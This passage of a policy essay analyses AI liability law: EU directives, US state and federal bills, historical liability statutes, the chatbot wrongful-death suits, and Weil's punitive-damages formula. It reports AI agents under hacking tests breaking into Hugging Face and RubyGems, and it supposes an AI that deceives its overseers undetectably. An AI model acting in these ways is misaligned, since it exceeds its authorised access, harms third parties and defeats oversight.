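The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. This settles a question that could defeat the participant in Weil's imaginary drug trial at the outset. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. A claimant must prove that the system was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or its link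 to her injury would be excessively difficult, she needs to show only that it is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link unless the developer proves otherwise. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence.

Under the directive, developers still don't have to pay if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence might cover an AI system that deceives its overseers in a way no existing test can detect. The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of their data, so a bank couldn't claim under it if an AI agent shut the bank down.

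The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help people who sue under national rules on fault. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system to behave as it did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

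The revised Product Liability Directive probably survived because it updated a system that every member state already had and that covered almost every industry. The AI Liability Directive would have changed national rules on fault, which vary from country to country, for one technology. This suggests reformers will move faster if they extend an existing liability law to AI than if they write a new one. Failed attempts also take time, since anyone who wanted to revive the AI Liability Directive today would be starting again more than four years after it was first proposed.

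The EU's AI Act is mainly regulation. It bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for risky systems and general-purpose models, and lets authorities fine companies that break the rules. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law's tendency to change more slowly than the technology it governs.

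The EU delayed parts of the AI Act after passing it. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products like medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, six days before the first deadline, an amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay also affects compensation, because under the revised Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Claimants can't rely on a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties apply.

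### What the American states have enacted

American states can legislate much faster than the EU. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If they failed, the state attorney general could have sued. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of how risky their use was, which could give the public a false sense of security.

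Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives people no new right to sue when an AI system injures them.

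New York's RAISE Act is similar. The legislature passed it in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Passage through the legislature therefore took only about a seventh of the time between the bill's introduction and the date it takes effect. Illinois' SB 315 also appears to rely on disclosure and audits instead of compensation.

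Disclosure laws could still help people who sue. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, a claimant has written proof of a precaution that the company itself thought reasonable. She would still have to prove that ignoring it caused her injury.

Colorado went further than requiring disclosure, then retreated. Its 2024 AI Act required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as lending. Only the attorney general could enforce it. The legislature passed the act within weeks but set a start date almost two years away, and later postponed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement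 based on notices to consumers. A privacy group complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The delay, meant to let companies prepare, also gave opponents two years to get rid of the original law.

The duties of care in California and Colorado never took effect, while the disclosure laws in California and New York survived. Though the sample is small, it makes California's twelve-month lead time a poor guide to how long a liability law would take.

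### After a disaster

Disasters can speed legislation up. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months later. The Act makes those responsible for a vessel or facility that spills oil strictly liable for clean-up and economic losses. It caps their liability unless they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

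Congress had been trying to write such a law since the mid-1970s, but the two chambers were deadlocked on several questions, including whether it should override stricter state laws. In 1986 they created a trust fund for oil spills without authorising anyone to spend the money. Representative Walter Jones introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act on 16 March 1989, eight days before the spill. The spill mainly forced Congress to settle its long-running disagreement, which it did by letting the stricter state laws stand. Counting from the mid-1970s, the law took about 15 years to pass.

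Congress passed the Superfund law about 28 months after New York declared a health emergency at Love Canal in August 1978. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls that developers had built beside a buried chemical dump, and its pollution became a national scandal. President Jimmy Carter's administration sent Congress a bill in June 1979, and Carter signed the law in December 1980, weeks before Ronald Reagan replaced him. The law made companies pay to clean up sites even where they had dumped the waste long before it passed.

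The Superfund law took about 28 months from the emergency, 11 months longer than the Oil Pollution Act took from its spill. Almost all of the difference came from drafting, since the administration spent ten months preparing its Superfund proposal. Once a draft existed, both laws took 17 or 18 months to pass. Two laws aren't enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that having a draft ready when a disaster happens saves about a year and does little to shorten debate in Congress.

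To pass the Superfund law before Reagan took office, its supporters dropped a provision that would have let people recover their medical costs from polluters, and deleted the words that made liability explicitly strict. They instead defined the standard of liability by reference to an older water pollution statute, and courts later held that this meant strict liability. People made ill by a polluter's chemicals still had to sue under state law.

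These two laws are famous partly because they passed. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 people and started a spill more than ten times the size of the one in Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act capped the operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs. The House voted that summer to remove the cap, but the bill died in the Senate, even though Democrats had a majority in both chambers. The cap remains, though regulators have since raised it for inflation.

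Congress can act within days when the purpose is to limit liability. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a public fund for victims and their families.

### A liability law for a young industry

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best American example of a liability law passed before the harm it was meant to address. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Manufacturers and electricity companies said they wouldn't build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover more than a small part of the risk. A government study published in March 1957 estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

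Congress passed the act that September, three months before the first full-scale commercial nuclear power station in the United States started up. Operators of large reactors had to buy as much insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. That was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

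A legislature can write liability law for a dangerous technology within about three years of opening the industry, without waiting for a catastrophe. But this law passed because the industry wanted it. The act assured victims a source of money and limited what companies could owe. Congress meant it to last ten years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2024, to 2065. Over time, Congress replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry but kept a cap on liability. A liability rule passed early can last for decades, including the parts that weaken it.

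### Congress since the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The breach is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss, since similar behaviour aimed at a hospital could have killed people. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists other incidents, including a May attack on the software registry RubyGems, which independent researchers later traced to OpenAI agents.

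*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by mid-September senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had cited the breach in a letter demanding a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess advanced AI. They had introduced the bill almost a year earlier.

Hawley also wants AI companies to pay for harm. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he told a hearing on 30 September that developers who expected to be liable might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. Scholars want liability in place early for the same reason. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Hawley is pushing for "strict" developer liability and that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

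The bill that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the next day wouldn't impose strict liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Those who run agents would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A victim suing a developer would still have to show that its safeguards were unreasonable, which is much the same difficulty as in a negligence claim. The bill also wouldn't help people harmed by AI systems in other ways, such as the participants in Weil's drug trial.

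Those participants might do better under the CLAIM Act, a draft bill House Democrat Lori Trahan released on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that developers would be liable when their systems cause harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Deceiving and coercing people into a drug trial would presumably count, and the participants might not have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Act more narrowly, as a bill about hacking.

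Most of the rival bills would regulate AI companies without giving victims a new right to compensation:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require safety plans, incident reports and audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.
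- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency existed.

Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes.

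President Donald Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him calling the danger a "hoax" and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being "morally bound" by it.

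Control of Congress changes in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override one. National Law Review says the Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but that many proposals will probably miss their chance before the 2028 election cycle.

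### Whether the breach has sped up legislation

The breach has probably sped up drafting. Hawley and Murphy announced their bill eleven weeks after the attack, and Trahan's draft followed within a week. Both proposals deal with harm that AI agents cause, and Hawley focused his hearing partly on the breach.

But Congress had liability proposals before July. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* announced. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that would have given developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act ten days after the attack ended,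 but they had published a draft in June, before the attack, that already included incident reports, audits and civil penalties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of the breach. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about human extinction, and Solender credits those warnings with reviving older bills. In the election that followed, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite.

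The attack on Hugging Face hasn't sped up liability legislation so far. The Senate had passed its version of the new oil spill law 19 weeks after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Almost 21 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, neither chamber has passed a bill to make AI developers liable, though the House spent six of those weeks in recess for the election. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators still didn't agree on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

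Congress has moved faster on computer chips. In late October the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues write that within about a month, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Several bills on the subject were already in circulation, the defence bill had to pass anyway, and both parties wanted to be tough on China. Drafts of liability legislation also exist, but so far they have neither a must-pass bill to be attached to nor the same level of agreement between the parties.

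The breach may also have been too small to prompt legislation, since it hit a website that most voters had never heard of. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Congress will pass a liability law only after a disaster, waiting for one defeats the purpose of early reform, though having a draft ready would still help the law pass sooner afterwards.

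### Why legislatures rarely expand liability

Weil observes that legislatures almost never expand liability. When they change tort law, they usually limit what victims can recover, as Congress did for nuclear operators and airlines. The usual explanation is that companies facing lawsuits are organised and know what a new rule would cost them, whereas most future victims don't yet know they will be victims. The Oil Pollution Act and the Superfund law are exceptions, and both followed disasters with visible victims.

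Weil thinks AI may be different, and the politics of 2026 partly support his view. Many people already see themselves as possible victims. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The heads of the companies have warned of catastrophe, which makes it awkward for them to argue that they shouldn't pay for one. Liability also appeals to some politicians who distrust regulation. Hawley objects to letting AI companies help write the rules that govern them, and a right to sue doesn't require an agency they could influence.

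The obstacle is that concern about AI doesn't automatically become support for liability. The AI companies have endorsed audits and oversight, which cost them far less than paying for a catastrophe would. AP's list of the leading proposals for the new Congress included safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and kill switches, but not liability.

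## How long courts take to settle who is liable

Judges can make AI developers more liable without waiting for Congress. As the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, they built most of American products liability largely without a vote by any legislature or electorate. But that took them about fifty years. Families have been suing chatbot companies over deaths since 2024, and courts still haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product.

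### How a lawsuit becomes law

A court can't make a rule until someone suffers an injury, finds a lawyer and files a claim. The developer then usually asks the judge to dismiss the claim. At this stage the judge assumes that everything the claimant alleges is true and decides only whether the claim could then succeed. This ruling can answer an important legal question within months of filing, but a trial judge's answer doesn't bind other judges.

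If the claim goes ahead, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses before trial. A jury usually decides the facts, such as whether the developer was careless, and the judge decides the law. The losing side can appeal. Trial courts must follow the appeals courts above them, and each state's supreme court has final authority over that state's tort law. Judges in other states can follow its decisions but don't have to.

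Federal courts also hear many tort cases, often because the parties come from different states. They have to apply state law. If the state's supreme court hasn't settled a question, they predict how it would rule, and it can later disagree.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies lead time by covering only products that reach the market after a set date. A court, however, normally applies a new rule to the case in which it announces the rule, so a company can lose under a rule that nobody had announced when it designed the product. A developer designing a system today therefore has some reason to guess what courts will hold in 2031.

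### Whether litigation is too slow for AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that tort law may develop too slowly to give frontier AI developers well-calibrated incentives. Without new legislation, the pace of tort law depends on how often relevant cases reach court. Because litigation is slow, expensive and unpleasant for both sides, most claims settle before a court can set a precedent.

A settlement compensates the claimant but creates no precedent. Settlements can also distort the precedents that do emerge, because a company facing many similar claims can settle those it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win. The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974. The claimant usually has only one case and little reason to turn down a good offer for the sake of future victims.

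But slow litigation can also make companies more careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of a long lawsuit and a settlement can strongly influence a company, whatever a court would eventually have decided. There is some evidence of this in AI. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide. Thubron attributes the change to the lawsuit, but OpenAI was also getting terrible publicity, and it loosened other mental health restrictions a month later.

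But a company can fear lawsuits without knowing which precautions to take. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this fear could even discourage companies from investigating or recording their models' risks, since a claimant might use the records to prove negligence. A clear rule could reward companies for investigating, but courts need cases before they can make one.

### From Buick to the 1965 rule

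In the early twentieth century, an injured person usually couldn't sue a manufacturer for carelessness unless she had bought the product directly from it. Most people bought cars from dealers, so the rule protected carmakers.

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the defect by inspecting it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use its product, if carelessness would make the product dangerous. MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. Other states took decades to follow, with Massachusetts adopting the rule in 1946 and Mississippi giving up the old one in 1966.

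*Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) removed the need to prove carelessness in some cases. Helen Henningsen was hurt when the steering failed on a new Plymouth made by Chrysler. Her husband had signed a contract that limited Chrysler's obligation to replacing defective parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit because the big carmakers all used the same terms and buyers couldn't negotiate them. It held that a new car comes with an implied promise that it is fit to drive, and that the promise also protects the buyer's family.

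Promises fall under contract law, which has its own technical requirements. After a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit William Greenman in the head, the tool's maker argued that he had complained too late to rely on any promise. The California Supreme Court held in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) that the delay didn't matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if a defect in its product injures someone, whatever the contract says. Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the opinion, had argued for this rule in 1944, 19 years before the court adopted it.

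Two years later, in 1965, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, included a similar rule in its *Restatement*, a summary of tort law that judges often follow. Under this rule, any business that sells a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The rule was not binding, but it gave judges a text they could adopt. Most states accepted some version within about a decade, though Virginia and North Carolina never did.

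Hyperdimensional explains that the institute's 1998 *Restatement* replaced strict liability for defective designs with a test much closer to negligence, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

This matters for AI because most complaints about chatbots concern their design. In states that follow the 1998 test, a claimant who persuades a court that an AI system is a product would still have to prove something very like carelessness. It is easier for claimants to win in California. A claimant there can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused her injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

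### Whether cars are a fair guide to AI

The fifty years from *MacPherson* to the 1965 rule probably overstate how long courts will need to settle liability for AI, because judges then had to invent strict liability for products and persuade each other that it was fair. With AI, they mostly have to decide whether an existing rule applies. Courts moved quickly once *Henningsen* had made the principle credible. *Greenman* followed within three years, and most states adopted strict liability within about fifteen.

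The courts' record on software is less encouraging. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, and remarked in passing that software might be one. In the 35 years since, courts have not settled whether software in general is a product.

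Courts have had few good opportunities to decide who is liable for faulty software. It usually costs people money or time, and tort law does much more for people with physical injuries. The newsletter Hyperdimensional adds that software companies still disclaim liability in contracts that their customers can't negotiate, as Chrysler did before *Henningsen*. It thinks this protection is weakening and gives the example of Snapchat's speed filter, which showed how fast a user was travelling. Families blamed the filter for fatal crashes. The newsletter says Snap was found liable, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 only that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts didn't block the families' claim.

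Courts now face the kind of case over chatbots that changed the law on cars, in which someone has died and the family blames the design. But chatbots change much faster than cars did. Judges in 1960 could draw on decades of similar car accidents, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the current lawsuits, from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any trial of its design. A ruling that GPT-4o lacked a particular safeguard might not be useful years later, although a ruling that chatbots are products still would be.

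### The first chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of conversations with a character on the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

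Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open after the ruling. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find that reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

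Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents rely on strict products liability and ordinary consumers' expectations, although courts have typically seen software as a service. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Thubron, it blamed his "misuse" of the chatbot and pointed out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide. The Raines' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

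In February 2026 the court consolidated twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the claimants' account of eight of them. Five of the eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in four the claimants argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had broken a law.

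By 1 December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside products liability. The families say OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that such choices are design defects. More than 15 months after the Raines filed, the court still hadn't decided which side is right.

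Earlier rulings on social media would support treating ChatGPT as either a product or a service. National Law Review contrasts a 2023 decision, which found that Facebook is more like a service, with an approach that examines each feature separately. A judge using the second approach might find a product defect in ChatGPT's age checks without treating its answers as a product.

Courts outside the San Francisco group may get there first, or reach different conclusions:

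- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawyers for both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let the two suits run in parallel, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He ruled only on procedure, so two courts could now disagree about the same conversations.
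- Survivors and families of victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing in a Florida federal court. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI asked the court in October to dismiss three of the suits, partly because ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". The claimants amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI asked again, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.
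- Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the states accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk. Consumer protection laws generally cover services as well as goods, so these suits may not answer the product question at all.

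The murder and the shooting are closer than Raine's death to the harms that worry Weil, because the people killed weren't the ones using the chatbot. OpenAI can hardly accuse them of misusing it, but it can argue that it isn't responsible for someone else's crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about that, as states have about whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings. If the judge in the Florida State case decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, that will also be hard to reconcile with the ruling by Conway, another federal judge in Florida.

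The older cases give a rough idea of how long a binding answer could take.

| Case | Injury | What happened | Time since injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MacPherson* | 1911 | New York's highest court ruled in 1916 | About 5 years |
| *Henningsen* | 1955 | New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1960 | 5 years |
| *Greenman* | 1957 | California Supreme Court ruled in 1963 | About 6 years |
| Snapchat speed filter | 2017 | Federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2021 | 4 years |
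| *Garcia* | February 2024 | Agreement to settle in January 2026 | 23 months |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | Product question open in December 2026 | Almost 20 months so far |

If *Raine* takes as long as *Henningsen* or *Greenman*, the California Supreme Court will rule in 2030 or 2031, and the decision will bind only California. That is later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder, but long before the expert panel's date of 2050. Either side could ask a higher court to decide the product question before trial, which might save years, but higher courts often refuse these requests.

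Having many cases makes it more likely that one will produce a precedent. If each of the 33 cases had a 95% chance of settling, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would settle is only 18% (0.95³³). But OpenAI could offer to settle the whole group at once, and the more cases there are, the more it gains from doing so.

### What courts could change soon

A court could decide that developing or running certain AI systems is abnormally dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable whether or not the system is a product. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law, so a judge would decide it, not a jury. In principle a judge could do so within months of a claim. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. Weil would hold any company whose own part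 was abnormally dangerous strictly liable, and the others liable only if they had been negligent.

Courts are reluctant to extend this category, especially to things that have left the maker's control. But that limit should help AI companies less than it helps other manufacturers, because AI companies run many of their most advanced models themselves and customers use them over the internet. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to tell one court that ChatGPT is a service it provides and another that ChatGPT had left its control.

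The chatbot suits are unlikely to lead to such a ruling. Focal News reports that the families mostly allege defective products, negligence and wrongful death. Chatbot use has also become very common, which counts against calling it abnormally dangerous. The case would be much stronger if autonomous agents shut down a hospital in an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses without proof of malice or recklessness, but he doubts they will. In some states judges can't, because the legislature has written a similar requirement into law. California's civil code requires malice, oppression or fraud, and a Florida statute requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The best-known chatbot suits are under way in those two states.

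The US Constitution is a further obstacle. Weil acknowledged to Filan that it limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. A near miss might cause $10 million of injuries but have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1 billion at the $10 million per life that Filan attributes to American regulators. Charging the developer for that risk would require $1 billion in punitive damages, 100 times the compensation, but a nine-to-one limit would allow only $90 million. State courts and legislatures can't lift a constitutional limit, so the Supreme Court would have to accept a far higher ratio for near misses.

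## Why liability has to be expected before the harm

Weil argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a statute can change what they build before anyone has sued under it. On this view, liability law could make AI safer even if courts need until 2030 or later to settle who is liable.

Weil concedes that developing strict liability and punitive damages through lawsuits may take too long, so he wants legislatures to act early. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says that letting courts make the law case by case works well when things move slowly. But if AI advances very fast, developers may make their most important decisions before a court has decided the first serious case.

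On this argument, the date of the statute matters more than the date of the first judgment. But the statute will deter developers only if they expect it to be in force when the harm happens, expect it to cover the systems they are building now, and expect victims to be able to collect.

### What Weil proposes

Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. He was still presenting the proposal in that form in February 2026, according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

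Strict liability is meant to influence whether a company builds or releases a system at all, which Weil thinks negligence law rarely does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to a driver who hits someone with an SUV. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Strict liability would give a company that had run all the usual tests a reason to wait for better ones.

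Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he points out that selling a product at all can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had defended themselves by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's behaviour, and found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

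If Ramakrishnan is right, developers already face more risk from the courts than Weil assumes, and a new statute would change their incentives less. But few of these cases have advanced far in court, so developers can't yet know which professor is right. A clear statute would remove that uncertainty.

Some draft laws already follow Weil's approach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, giving them a reason to make the models safe before release. Weil has also worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under these bills, a developer would be strictly liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company between the developer and the user intended the outcome or could reasonably have anticipated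 it.

### How he would calculate punitive damages

In Weil's imaginary drug trial, 100 participants lose $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, one so large that no firm or insurer could pay for it, with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

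Weil would charge the company this amount as punitive damages, which gives each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000. Nobody could collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe, so he would make the company pay for the risk while it still can. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund instead of giving it all to the participants.

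Another of his posts, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, C_P is the claimant's compensation, and C_T is the total harm the company can be expected to compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

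Every participant in the drug trial suffers the same kind of injury, so each receives 1% of $2 billion. If the system had also overcharged some customers because of an unrelated billing error, those customers would get no punitive damages, since fixing the billing wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. Weil wants to stop companies from reducing their punitive damages by preventing small harms while leaving the large risk untouched, but companies could still reduce them this way by preventing every small harm.

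The jury has to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or deployed the system, which is very hard. Weil told Filan that juries could get individual cases quite wrong without ruining the incentive, as long as they didn't consistently err in the same direction.

### How much of the incentive reaches the developer

A simple calculation can show how delay and doubt weaken liability. The figures here are only an illustration.

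A precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1% saves society $100 million in expectation, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that. But the developer will spend only as much on it as the developer itself expects to save.

| What the developer takes into account | Most it would spend on the precaution |
|---|---|
| It would certainly pay for the harm at once | $100 million |
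| There is only a 50% chance that it will have to pay | $50 million |
| It would pay six years later, and discounts future money at 10% a year | About $28 million |
| It sees a 50% chance that nobody will collect a judgment after transformative AI arrives | About $14 million |

A $30 million precaution would be well worth its cost to society, but this developer would skip it. The six-year delay roughly matches the time the car cases took to get from injury to a binding ruling. Some courts add interest to awards, which would offset part of the delay's effect.

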